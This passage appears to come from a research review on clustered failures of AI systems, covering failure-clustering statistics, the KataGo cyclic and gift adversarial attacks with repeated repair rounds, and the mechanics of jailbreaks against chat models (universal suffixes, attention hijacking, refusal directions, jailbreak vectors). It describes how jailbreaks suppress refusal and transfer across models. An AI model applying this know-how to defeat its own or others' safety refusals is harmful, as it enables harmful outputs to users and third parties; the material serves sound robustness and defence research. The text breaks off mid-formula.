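Huang and colleagues also report that models with higher error rates have more clusters, which they interpret as a sign of more diverse weaknesses. But the average cluster size was between 10.6 and 13.6 in all four models for which they list sizes. If cluster size hardly changes, a model with twice as many failures will have about twice as many clusters, even if its failures are no more varied.

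They also trained two models on the failures. Performance on error-prone questions improved with up to 150 or 200 training examples, then levelled off or fell slightly, while performance on general benchmarks stayed stable. This fits the idea that a few examples can fix a whole family of mistakes, but extra training on the same subjects could produce the same improvement.

### Clusters in data that has none

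A clustering algorithm can return clusters whether or not the data contain any. For example, if we ask a standard algorithm for two clusters in 1,000 numbers spaced evenly between 0 and 1, it will split them at 0.5.

A common way to judge clusters is the silhouette score. For each item, let $a$ be its average distance to the other members of its own cluster and $b$ its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. The item's score is

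$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)},$$

and the silhouette score is the average over all items. It is 1 for perfectly tight, well-separated clusters and around 0 when the clusters overlap completely. The two halves of the evenly spaced numbers score about 0.63, although there is no gap between them.

*FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) clustered 1,253 benchmark tasks that at least one of four leading models had failed. It described each task mainly by which of 18 models passed it, with a small weight on the task's text. This produced 25 clusters with a silhouette score of 0.119. A task with that score is only about 12% closer to the members of its own cluster than to those of the nearest other cluster.

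Saban defends the score with a permutation test. He shuffled each model's results among the tasks, which preserves the model's pass rate but breaks any link between the failures of different models. He kept every task in its original cluster and recalculated the silhouette score. In 1,000 shuffles the average score was −0.085, and none came near the 0.140 from the real data in that run.

But this test would also find clusters in the evenly spaced numbers. If we shuffle the numbers among the items and leave each item in its old cluster, both clusters contain a mix of high and low numbers and the score falls to about 0. The original score of 0.63 then looks highly significant. If we instead rerun the clustering algorithm after each shuffle, it cuts the numbers at 0.5 and the score is 0.63 every time, which correctly shows no evidence of clusters. Saban did not rerun the clustering, in order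 to save computing time.

Shuffling also removed patterns unrelated to clusters. Twelve of the 18 models had no results on three of the six benchmarks, and Saban filled each gap with the model's average. Half of the 1,253 tasks therefore had the same twelve filled-in values, which alone makes them look alike. Tasks also differ in difficulty. If they ranged smoothly from easy to hard, different models would tend to fail on the same tasks even without distinct groups.

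A suitable null test would create artificial data with these patterns but no clusters, repeat the whole procedure on them, and compare the scores with those from the real data. For pass/fail data, one can shuffle the results separately within each set of benchmarks that the same models took, so that every model keeps its number of passes and every task keeps the number of models that passed it.

To test whether a model's failures are clustered, one can shuffle the "right" and "wrong" labels among the inputs, search again for clusters with high error rates, and compare the results with the original ones. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of failing on each of 1,000 questions, and an algorithm divides the questions by topic into 50 clusters of 20. The probability that at least one cluster has an error rate of 25% or more by chance alone is 89%. An algorithm that also uses the errors to form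 its clusters will find even higher error rates. The comparison requires data on successes as well as failures, such as a survey that records every answer on a fixed grid of prompts.

A very high silhouette score can be just as uninformative. Saban also clustered 363 tasks in which five models took part in conversations of varying length, and reports a score of 0.92. For these tasks he recorded only whether each model passed, so only 32 patterns were possible. If coin tosses decided whether each model passed, about 11 tasks would share each pattern, and grouping identical patterns would give a perfect score of 1.

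The clusters may still have a practical use. Saban used 50 tasks spread across the 25 clusters to rank a new model's weaknesses. This ranking had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the full results, compared with 0.34 for 50 tasks chosen at random. But he defined the weaknesses by the same clusters, which favours a sample that covers all of them. At 100 tasks, sampling across clusters no longer did better than sampling evenly from each benchmark.

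### Failures that gather around particular questions

Comparing failures within groups chosen in advance avoids many of these problems. In *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used six rewrites of each of 500 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects. One rewrite, for example, added an irrelevant statement. The language model Qwen3-32B answered 399 of the original questions correctly but got 8.1% of the rewrites of those questions wrong (193 of 2,394).

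If these failures were spread randomly across the 399 questions, we would expect about 158 questions to have at least one failing rewrite. Only 93 did, so the failures were concentrated on certain questions. But the model answered at least one rewrite correctly for 92 of those 93.

Hu and colleagues could predict the failures from three measurements: how far the correct answer was ahead of its closest rival on the original question, how much the rewrite changed the activations at a late layer, and how much that difference grew over the next two layers. They fitted a formula on five kinds of rewrite and tested it on the sixth, using different questions. It ranked a failing rewrite above a successful one about 95% of the time. With only the correct answer's lead, it did so 87% of the time. Many of the failures can therefore be grouped as questions that the model only just gets right, even though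 they may have no topic or wording in common.

This family is useful for finding new failures. In a search over 241 unused questions, rewrites the formula rated high-risk failed 20% of the time, compared with 2.5% for those it rated low-risk.

The failures look harder to repair as a group. In a later experiment with new questions, Hu and colleagues adjusted the activations in one part of the network to try to restore the correct answer. An adjustment calculated from the original wording of the same question repaired 16 of 37 failures. Adjustments from other questions with the same answer letter worked in 10 of 148 attempts, and random ones never worked. So these failures do not seem to share one direction in the activations, whereas universal perturbations rely on shared pixel directions.

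The failures also depended on the order of the answer options. The team tried four orders, and of the 32 rewrites that failed in at least one, 28 failed in only one and none failed in all four. The sample is small, but it suggests that most of these failures are isolated points in the raw input space, since the model stops failing when the options are reordered.

Some of the failures may not be mistakes. When Hu and colleagues had an AI system screen 600 of the MMLU rewrites, it rejected more than half because they might have changed the task. The formula worked about equally well on the rewrites that passed.

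### How often different models make the same mistakes

Attacks on one model often work on another, and models can also share ordinary mistakes. Saban's data give a count of these shared mistakes for four leading models of early 2026, two from Anthropic and two from OpenAI. The last column is calculated from his figures for tasks on which the four disagreed.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Failed by at least one model | Failed by all four |
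|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 500 | 133 | 23 |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 500 | 39 | 0 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 164 | 29 | 4 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 500 | 106 | 0 |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 500 | 455 | 356 |
| MBPP (programming) | 500 | 491 | 453 |

The MMLU and MBPP figures are probably wrong. If all four models failed 356 of the 500 MMLU questions, each answered at most 29% correctly, hardly better than guessing among four options. Qwen3-32B answered 80% correctly in Hu and colleagues' experiment. The most likely explanation is a grading fault, especially since the same four models nearly always passed the programming tasks in HumanEval. MMLU and MBPP supply 946 of the 1,253 tasks that Saban clustered, so the fault may also have shaped many of his 25 clusters.

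The other four benchmarks look more plausible. Of the 307 tasks that at least one model failed, all four models failed 27, or 9%. This share is small, but far larger than we would expect if the models failed independently. On GSM8K, the models together failed 133 different questions. All four failed 23 of these, compared with about 0.015 expected if their failures were independent. However, some questions are harder than others, and a wrong answer in the benchmark would make every model appear to fail. The counts also don't show whether the models gave the same wrong answer.

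Knowing where similar models fail helps predict where a new one will. Saban omitted one model at a time and used the most similar remaining model to predict which clusters the omitted model would mostly fail. These predictions ranked a failed cluster above a passed one 88% of the time, compared with 74% for a majority vote of all the other models.

Hu and colleagues took the 378 MMLU questions that Qwen3-32B and Google's Gemma 4 31B had both answered correctly in their original form, and ranked them by how easily rewrites made each model fail. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.44, where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 the same order. The two models therefore tend to be vulnerable to rewrites of the same questions, but a developer who knew only Qwen's weak questions would still miss many of Gemma's.

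## A superhuman Go program that stayed beatable after repeated repairs

Training does not always remove a group of failures, even when people can name it. Researchers have tested this several times on KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, found a way to beat KataGo that a human amateur can easily stop. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three kinds of repair. Newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with variants of the same method.

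### How the cyclic attack works

Go players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19 lines, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins. Neighbouring stones of the same colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the group and removes it from the board.

In a cyclic attack, the attacker makes a small, weak group, lets KataGo surround it with a ring of stones, and then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group inside it, but it plays elsewhere until the attacker fills the ring's last liberty. For most of the game KataGo estimates its chance of winning at over 99%, and this estimate often collapses only one move before the capture.

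KataGo combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search that explores how the game might continue. Researchers measure the amount of search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move. A KataGo network from late 2023 needs only 64 visits to play better than any human.

Wang and colleagues trained a smaller network to attack KataGo. The attacker began with random weights and played many games against fixed copies of KataGo, learning only from its own moves. It first played early, weak versions, then stronger ones with more search. During its own search, the attacker could run KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, but it had no access to that network's weights.

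The first attacker they trained this way found a different weakness. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and this attacker tricked KataGo into passing while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search. The team then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result. The attacker lost all 1,000 games against the repaired program, which played ordinary Go about as well as before. The next attacker, trained against the repaired program, won no games by this trick. One repair was enough because programmers could write a rule that covered the whole family of failures.

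The next attacker learned the cyclic attack instead. It won 97% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, and 72% of 50 games at 10 million visits, a setting that takes more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer. Its training took about 14% as much computation as KataGo's. The attacker still loses to human amateurs, so it must be exploiting a specific weakness in KataGo rather than playing well.

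Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the attacker's games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. Other Go programs share this weakness. Pelrine beat Leela Zero, and other people have since beaten ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai in the same way. Even the trained attacker, which was still predicting KataGo's replies, won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo.

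### Why KataGo might misjudge rings

In a discussion of *Go has been un-solved*, KataGo's creator, David Wu, said he suspects that the network estimates a group's safety with a simple procedure that passes information about liberties between neighbouring points. On a ring, the same information can arrive from both directions, so the network might count some liberties twice. Rings are so rare in ordinary games that the procedure would work more than 99.9% of the time, so training would do little to replace it with a better one. Wu was more than 70% confident that the network's design and the shortage of examples were the main reasons for the weakness.

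Wang and colleagues also found signs of the ring in the network's activations. They compared a position containing a ring with one that differed by a single stone, which broke the ring. The activations were similar up to layer 25, but a few parts of layer 26 responded very differently. Training KataGo on cyclic positions changed those parts in much the same way as breaking the ring did. Cyclic positions share a simple description and perhaps an activation pattern, and both are reasons to hope that training on some rings will fix failures on others.

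### Training on cyclic positions

In December 2022, KataGo's developers had it begin 0.08% of its practice games from positions with a partly built ring. They later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against KataGo at 32 visits. But Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the repaired network, and the retrained attacker used a slightly different ring to win 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

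Tseng and colleagues continued the tests with KataGo networks from December 2023 and May 2024. They report that the original attacker never won after this kind of repair, but further training brought its win rate back up to 92%, using 8% as much computation as went into the defended program. The attacker won less often when KataGo searched more. The table shows how often a newly trained cyclic attacker won against each version.

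| Version of KataGo | At 4,096 visits | With more search |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022, before any repair | 97% | 72% (10 million visits) |
| May 2023, after 5 months of cyclic positions | 47% | 17.5% (100,000 visits) |
| December 2023, after a year | 65% | 27% (65,536 visits) |
| May 2024, after 17 months | 75% | 56% (65,536 visits) |
| Nine rounds of attack and repair (described below) | 59% | 42% (65,536 visits) |

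Each attacker was trained differently, so the rise from 47% to 75% doesn't mean that KataGo was getting worse. But it is no evidence that longer training on cyclic positions was fixing the weakness.

The May 2024 network shows how narrow the repair was. Three months earlier, Wu had added positions from the cyclic attacker that beat the December network, and that attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits then fell from 65% to 3%. Tseng and colleagues took an older attacker and trained it against the May network for the equivalent of 293 days on one V100 graphics processor. The retrained attacker makes a larger, oblong ring and wins 75% of the time.

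This attacker also worked against the December network, which it had never trained against. At 65,536 visits it won 35% of games, more than the 27% won by the attacker built for that network. So the December network was already vulnerable to large rings, and the repair in between had fixed a different variant. Pelrine's own attempts against the December network support this. He needed more than 20 tries to copy the earlier attacker at 512 visits but won with a large ring on his third try, at 4,096 visits.

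### Nine rounds of attack and repair

Even if each repair fixes only some variants, repeated repairs might eventually fix them all. Tseng and colleagues tried this in rounds, each time training KataGo until it stopped improving against the latest attacker, then training the attacker against the repaired KataGo. During the repairs, KataGo played 18% of its games against the attacker and the rest against itself, to preserve its general skill.

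Each repaired version soon won more than 95% of games at 256 visits against the attacker it trained on, and it generally beat the earlier attackers too. But after the ninth repair, the ninth attacker won 42% of games at 65,536 visits.

All nine attackers used rings. They differed in the size and position of the ring and, most of all, in the shape of the small group inside it. These differences hardly matter to people, who can defend against every variant by capturing the inner group in time. Tseng and colleagues think anyone who knows how to beat one attacker almost certainly knows how to beat them all.

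They also trained a new attacker that was not used in the nine rounds. It started from an early version of the original attacker that had not yet learned to use rings, but it still ended up using one. Trained with less than 5% of the computation used to train the victim, it won 81% of games at 512 visits. Another new attacker, which started from the finished cyclic attacker, won 91% at the same setting.

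A weak attacker can make a repair look better than it is. The attackers in rounds five, six and eight did badly against the versions of KataGo they were training to beat, so developers who had stopped after round five might have thought the problem was solved. The ninth attacker later beat every repaired version, so the earlier attackers had probably missed failures that were already there.

### Changing the network's design

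KataGo used a convolutional network, which processes the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods. Tseng and colleagues replaced it with a vision transformer, which can compare distant parts of the board directly, and trained the new network from scratch. The new program played at about the level of a top professional and won two of three games against professionals.

The original attacker, with no further training, won 2.5% of games against the transformer at 512 visits. After further training, it won 78% at 65,536 visits. It still used rings, but its attacks tended to involve small inner groups and crowded boards.

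Tseng and colleagues also built a position by hand on an 11 by 11 board. Black was winning, but at 512 visits the transformer gave White a 79.9% chance of winning on average. When they changed one stone to break the ring, the figure fell to 1.7%, which was about right. If we measure distance by the number of stones that differ, the misjudged position is only one stone away from a correctly judged one. The failures have the ring in common, and a player can see it at once even though changing a single stone can break it.

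The result is evidence against convolution as the cause of the weakness, though a much deeper transformer might do better. The shortage of examples remains a plausible cause, because the transformer was also trained through self-play, which would rarely have produced a ring.

Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, report more encouraging results for a network that mixes convolutional and transformer layers. They had the original attacker play 720 games from 24 positions that already contained a ring. The attacker won 23.9% of games against the mixed network, compared with 70.4% against a purely convolutional one. However, they did not retrain the attacker against the new network, and KataGo's repairs had also looked successful until researchers retrained an attacker against them.

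### The gift attack

KataGo has another weakness besides rings. Tseng and colleagues trained another attacker against the December 2023 network, again starting from the early version that had not discovered rings, and used 6% of the victim's training computation. It won 91% of games at 512 visits by getting KataGo to give away two stones for no benefit.

After the attacker captures the two stones, KataGo needs to capture one stone back, but the rules forbid this because it would repeat an earlier position of the whole board. The delay lets the attacker save a group that had seemed certain to die, and KataGo loses the game.

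Wu examined the network's estimates for these positions and explained them in the comments on *Beyond the board*. The estimates stayed the same when he changed the rule about repeated positions, even though that rule decides who wins. Similar shapes appear fairly often in ordinary games, where the rule makes no difference, so the network has probably learned to treat them all as harmless.

The gift attack succeeds less often as KataGo searches more, with a sharp drop above 1,024 visits. The damage comes only two or three moves after KataGo's mistake, soon enough for the search to find it, but in a cyclic attack the decisive mistake can come many moves before the capture.

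The gift attacker won no games against the 2022 version of KataGo or against the transformer, even when they used only 4 visits. But Wu found that older KataGo networks also misjudged the positions this attacker creates, so they seem to share the weakness even though the attacker didn't lead them into it. When an attack works on one program but not another, that is therefore weak evidence that the two have different failures.

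After Wu added positions from the gift attack to KataGo's training, the attacker won none of 200 games at 512 visits. If this family of failures consists of one shape and one order of moves, as his explanation suggests, the added training may have fixed all of it. But the cyclic attackers also did badly just after each repair, so only a newly trained gift attacker could test whether the fix is complete.

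### One family, many repairs

Wu points out that the term "cyclic group" covers an enormous variety of situations. Rings differ in size, in how many liberties they have, and in whether they enclose safe empty points of their own. The group inside may be alive, dead or undecided, and the ring may or may not be racing to capture a group outside it. Ten such features with only two possibilities each would give 1,024 combinations. According to Wu, an attacker tends to find one or two flaws somewhat arbitrarily and exploit those, because it has little reason to look for others.

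In terms of the repair model, the cyclic family contains many patch regions, though no one knows how many. Training the nine attackers took 5,114 GPU-days, or about 570 each. At that rate, finding a hundred more variants would take about 57,000 GPU-days, more than two and a half times the computation that produced the original 2022 network.

Some repairs protected KataGo against more than the exact variant used in training. During the first four of the nine rounds, it got steadily better at resisting a cyclic attacker it had never trained against, one built for the December 2023 network. That attacker won only 5% of games against the final version. But the benefit was uneven, because in the reverse test the ninth attacker won 36% of games against the December network at 4,096 visits. A repair evidently carries over to some unseen rings but not others, and developers can't tell which from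 the names people give the shapes.

The repairs also made KataGo harder to beat. The two new attackers that did well against the final version at 512 visits rarely won at 4,096 visits, where their win rates fell from 81% to 4% and from 91% to 5%. Their progress had levelled off by then, though the original attacker had also gone through a long flat stretch in training before suddenly improving. More search therefore helps the repaired KataGo against these two attackers, but it does not remove the weakness. The ninth attacker, which had trained only against 512 visits or fewer, still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits.

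The attackers' computation also looks smaller than it was, because the percentages compare it with all of KataGo's training, most of which had nothing to do with repairs. The nine rounds of repairs took only 282 GPU-days, about one eighteenth of what the attacks took. Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending against any fixed attack takes little compute, and that a large enough collection of attacks might make a Go program fully robust. But developers have to find a variant before they can train on it, so they also need the compute for the attacks. KataGo also lost some general skill over the nine rounds, and the unrepaired version beat the final one in 66% of games at 4,096 visits.

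### KataGo since 2024

KataGo's best-known recent defeat came in July 2026, when Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it two games to one, according to the Korean reporter 강 (2026) in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*. Shin had a two-stone head start and appears to have won by ordinary good play, without using a ring.

A month later, the Chinese champion Ke Jie said in a livestream that people could now beat the best Go programs by pretending to be hopeless players. According to 凤凰网科技's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), he described a messy style that people had copied from a very weak program, and that works even after giving the AI nine stones. This closely resembles the cyclic attack and Pelrine's nine-stone win, but it is a player's general claim, not a test of a particular network. Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* also lists circular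 groups among the things Go programs still struggle with.

KataGo moved to a transformer design in the summer of 2026. AI Sensei, a service that analyses people's games, reports in its announcement *Transformers are here* that the new network is significantly stronger and makes fewer mistakes in complicated fights. Greater strength alone gives little reason to expect it to handle rings safely, because KataGo was already far better than any human when the first cyclic attacker beat it 97% of the time.

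## Jailbreaks that work on many requests and many models

Some failures of chat models share a piece of text, much as KataGo's cyclic failures share a shape that any player can see. In 2023 researchers found short strings of apparent gibberish that made chat models answer harmful requests they would normally refuse. One string, added to the end of a request, worked on many requests, and often on models that the researchers had not used to find it. Such a string is called a universal suffix, and it is the text counterpart of the universal perturbations that fool image classifiers.

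If a single string can make a model answer most requests it would otherwise refuse, those failures may share a cause inside the model, and developers could perhaps fix them together. Researchers have since looked for that cause in models' activations and measured how often jailbreaks that work on one model also work on others.

### Universal suffixes in 2023

Attacks that work on many inputs are older than chat models. *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (2019) describes short sequences of words that make a language model fail when added to any input. Because these triggers don't depend on the input, they can expose general patterns in a model's behavior, such as a reliance on biases in its training data.

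In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to chat models trained to refuse harmful requests. They used an automatic search to find one suffix that would make a model comply with 25 harmful requests, then tested it on 100 others. On Vicuna 7B, an open model, it worked on all 25 original requests and 98% of the new ones. On Llama 2 7B Chat, a suffix made the same way worked on 88% of the original requests and 84% of the new ones. The weakness these suffixes exploited therefore hardly depended on the request.

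To test transfer, the team fitted suffixes to Vicuna models alone or to both Vicuna and Guanaco, another family of open models. They then tried the suffixes on five commercial models whose internals they could not see. The table gives the percentage of 388 harmful requests on which the attack worked.

| Model | Plain request | Best Vicuna suffix | Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | Any of four suffixes |
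|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8 | 34.3 | 47.4 | 86.6 |
| GPT-4 | 8.0 | 34.5 | 29.1 | 46.9 |
| Claude 1 | 0.0 | 2.6 | 37.6 | 47.9 |
| Claude 2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.0 | 31.7 | 36.1 | 66.0 |

The PaLM 2 figures are not comparable with the others, because for that model the team sampled eight replies per prompt and counted the attack as successful if any of them was harmful.

The suffixes worked on partly different requests. On GPT-4, three of the four worked on 34.5%, 29.1% and 24.2% of requests, and at least one of the four worked on 46.9%. This is higher than the best suffix's 34.5%, so other suffixes worked on some requests that it missed. But if the suffixes' successes had been independent, those three alone would have covered about 65%, so some requests were easier to jailbreak than others.

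Zou and colleagues suggest that the GPT models were especially vulnerable because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's outputs. They also found that transfer first rose and then fell as the search went on, probably because the suffix had begun to fit peculiarities of the models used in the search.

The success of such suffixes varies widely across later models. In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) fitted each suffix to a single request and tested it on hundreds of others. The average suffix worked on 35% of requests to Qwen2.5 1.5B, 11% to Gemma 2 2B and 2% to Llama 3.1 8B. These rates are not directly comparable with the 2023 ones, because Zou and colleagues fitted each suffix to 25 requests at once.

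### Why some suffixes work on more requests

Ben-Tov and colleagues made 1,200 suffixes for Gemma 2 2B and combined them with 741 harmful requests, giving nearly 900,000 prompts. Most suffixes worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%. The team made all the suffixes the same way, so something about the suffixes themselves must explain the difference.

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Chat software inserts a few fixed tokens between the user's message and the reply to mark the start of the model's turn. The model computes the first token of its reply from its activations at the last of these fixed tokens. Its attention layers, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, have to bring everything relevant about the request to that last token.

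Ben-Tov and colleagues blocked attention from the suffix to the fixed tokens in 1,000 successful jailbreaks, and nearly all of the attacks then failed. Blocking attention from the suffix to other parts of the text only occasionally made them fail. In the reverse experiment, the team copied the attention layers' output at the fixed tokens from a successful attack into a failed attack on the same request. The failed attack then succeeded in most of the 300 pairs.

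They next measured how much of the information arriving at the last fixed token came from the suffix. Let $Y_i$ be the vector that token $i$ contributes to an attention layer's output there, and let $Y$ be the sum of all these contributions. The dominance of a group of tokens $T$ is

$$D_T = \frac{\left(\sum_{i \in T} Y_i\right)\cdot Y}{\lVert Y\rVert^2}.$$

The dominance scores of all the tokens add up to 1, so a suffix that scores 0.9 leaves only 0.1 for the request and everything else. The automatically found suffixes scored at least about 1.5 times as high as other kinds of added text, including handwritten jailbreaks. In some layers they accounted for nearly all of the output, and the harmful request for almost none. This may explain why the same suffix works on many requests, since changing the request should make little difference if it barely influences the start of the reply.

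Among 350 suffixes, dominance at layer 20 had a rank correlation of 0.55 with the share of requests on which a suffix worked. The relationship also held for dominance measured only in failed attacks, so it was not just a side effect of success. The correlation is moderate and accounts for about 30% of the variation in the suffixes' ranks.

Older work suggests that the suffixes may also resemble meaningful harmful prompts to the model, even when they look like gibberish to people. *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?* (2023) studied triggers that made GPT-2, an early language model, produce racist text. In the model's embedding space, the triggers lay close to the text used to find them and to unseen sentences with similar meanings.

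Ben-Tov and colleagues also used their finding to repair the models. While a model processed a prompt, they took the strongest 1% of attention connections from the user's tokens to the fixed tokens and reduced them to a tenth of their strength. On 1,500 attacks, the success rate fell from 60% to 9% for Gemma 2, 16% for Qwen2.5 and 24% for Llama 3.1. Scores on two tests of ordinary ability fell by at most about 2 percentage points. The repair didn't need a list of known suffixes, which is good evidence that these failures have a common cause.

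The attacks in this collection had worked to varying degrees on the unrepaired models. As with KataGo, attacks newly fitted to the repaired models would be a harder test. Handwritten jailbreaks dominate the fixed tokens less, and the same repair may do little against them.

### Directions that control refusal

Jailbreaks without a suffix could still share a cause if they all interfere with the same internal step. One candidate is the step at which a model decides to refuse. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for this step by comparing a model's activations on harmful and harmless instructions. They averaged each set and subtracted one average from the other to get a vector $r$. For any activation vector $h$, one can then remove the part that lies along $r$:

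$$h' = h - (\hat r \cdot h)\,\hat r, \qquad \hat r = \frac{r}{\lVert r\rVert}.$$

The team did this at every layer and every token while the models responded to 100 harmful instructions. The models normally refused nearly all of them, but with the direction removed they largely stopped refusing. Adding $r$ to the activations made the models refuse harmless instructions. Researchers still use the method on newer models. For example, *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) extracts such a direction from Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B and checks that adding and removing it have the expected effects.

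These experiments show that one direction can control refusal, but other directions might also control it. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) used gradients to search for them in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*. They trained each direction so that removing it would make the model answer harmful requests but leave its answers to harmless ones unchanged, and adding it would make the model refuse harmless requests.

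They then looked for whole sets of such directions. Starting from perpendicular directions $b_1, \dots, b_N$, they required every combination

$$\lambda_1 b_1 + \dots + \lambda_N b_N, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0,$$

to control refusal too, apart from the zero vector. These combinations form a cone, much like the wedge of successful pixel perturbations around an image. The team found cones with up to five dimensions in every model they tested from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families.

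To check a cone, they chose 256 directions from it at random and removed each one separately. As the cone's number of dimensions grew, more of these directions had little effect on refusal, especially in small models. Larger models seemed to support larger cones, perhaps because their activations have more dimensions. The activations of the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model have 5,120 dimensions, so a five-dimensional cone occupies very few of them.

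Perpendicular directions can still depend on each other. When Wollschläger and colleagues removed one direction, a perpendicular one often became weaker in later layers. So they trained new directions such that removing one hardly changed how strongly the others appeared at any layer. They found several, although each additional one had less effect. In Gemma 2 2B, removing four or more of these together stopped refusal more effectively than removing the original single direction.

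Text in a prompt can influence at least one of these directions. Suffixes that Wollschläger and colleagues fitted partly to suppress the first independent direction jailbroke the model 36% of the time, about as often as removing the direction itself. A defence that protected only the original direction might therefore miss some attacks. However, the team trained all their directions towards the same target replies, so they may have missed mechanisms that produce refusal differently.

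*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of unsafe requests, unclear requests and tasks the model can't do. Each has its own direction, but the directions for safety refusals lie closer to each other than to the rest. Adding any of the directions produces much the same trade-off between refusing what the model should refuse and refusing too much. The paper traces this to internal features that all the refusals share, along with others that mainly affect the wording of the refusal. Whether refusal has one direction or many therefore depends partly on whether researchers compare the directions or their effects.

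A model may also represent a request as harmful without refusing it. According to *Minionese* (2026), Zhao and colleagues (2025) found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, and some jailbreaks suppressed refusal while the model still represented the request as harmful. Two jailbreaks could therefore produce the same harmful answer by interfering at different points.

### Comparing different kinds of jailbreak

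To compare jailbreaks, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, applied 25 types, including role-play, unusual formatting rules and automatically found suffixes, to 352 harmful requests. For each type that worked well on a model, they took the activations at the end of a prompt with the jailbreak, subtracted those for the same request without it, and averaged the differences. This gave one vector per effective type for each of four chat models.

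In a two-dimensional plot of the differences, prompts with the same type of jailbreak clustered together. Even the suffix prompts did, although each request had its own string. The vectors for different types were also similar, with cosines mostly between 0.4 and 0.6. Unrelated random vectors with thousands of dimensions would have a cosine near 0.

Suppose that every vector is the sum of a common part $c$ and an individual part, that all these parts are perpendicular, and that the individual parts have equal length $u$. The cosine between any two vectors is then

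$$\frac{\lVert c\rVert^2}{\lVert c\rVert^2 + u^2}.$$

A cosine of 0.5 would mean the common and individual parts are equally long. Some of the common part may come from adding any instructions to a request, even harmless ones.

Ball and colleagues then tested whether one type's vector could stop another type from working. They collected 20 successful jailbreaks of each type, so the success rate started at 100%, and subtracted a vector from the activations at every token. The table gives the success rate afterwards, averaged over all the types tested on each model.

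| Model | Lowest and highest, by vector | Random vector of the same length |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 0% to 13% | 66% |
| Vicuna 7B | 0% to 14% | 57% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 0% to 0.4% | 61% |
| MPT 7B | 0% to 11% | 71% |

So a vector made from one type of jailbreak stopped most successful jailbreaks of the other types. The random vector helped much less, and some of its apparent successes were garbled answers. Ball and colleagues also added each vector to the activations for plain harmful requests. The models then gave harmful answers to between 27% and 93% of the requests, depending on the vector and model, compared with at most 19% for a random vector.

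This is strong evidence of a common component, but subtracting a vector may not be a good repair. Arditi and colleagues made models refuse harmless instructions by adding the refusal direction. If a jailbreak vector points partly away from refusal, subtracting it may have the same effect. The table covers only harmful requests, so it doesn't show how many harmless ones the altered models would refuse.

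Ball and colleagues also examined whether jailbreaks work by weakening the activations associated with harmfulness. Successful jailbreaks weakened them in most of the models, but the types that weakened them most were not the most successful. On Qwen1.5 14B, one role-play jailbreak worked on 97% of requests even though it weakened these activations relatively little. Jailbreaks may therefore prevent refusal in more than one way, which would be consistent with the separate directions Zhao and colleagues found.

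*Shaping the Safety Boundaries* (Gao, Geng et al., 2024) argued that earlier studies used too few prompts, typically about 100, to show how jailbreaks are arranged. In one small comparison, a straight line separated the activations of harmless and harmful prompts, but no straight line separated them when there were 5,000 prompts of each kind. Gao and colleagues analysed 32,507 prompts, including jailbreaks from seven methods, mainly on a version of Vicuna 7B.

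In Gao and colleagues' plots, the jailbreak activations in the early layers were widely scattered but mostly lay outside the area occupied by plain harmful requests. They moved closer to harmless prompts in the middle layers, and in the deep layers they formed a cluster that partly overlapped the harmful one. This is compatible with Ball and colleagues' results, which came from the middle layer of each model and compared every jailbreak with its own plain request. Jailbreaks that differ early in the network may still come to affect refusal in similar ways. However, the plots reduce thousands of dimensions to two, which can distort the distances between prompts.

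Gao and colleagues also shifted the activations of plain harmful requests in random directions. The model resisted more than 99% of the requests at first, but its resistance fell sharply once the shift reached a certain size, which was larger in deeper layers. They call this limit the safety boundary. Since the directions were random, the model apparently recognises harmful requests only inside a limited area of activation space, and an attack can push activations out of that area in many directions.

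A repair could still cover all those directions by keeping activations inside the boundary. Gao and colleagues replaced each activation value $x$ in selected layers with

$$x' = \alpha \tanh\bigl(\beta(x-\mu)\bigr) + \mu,$$

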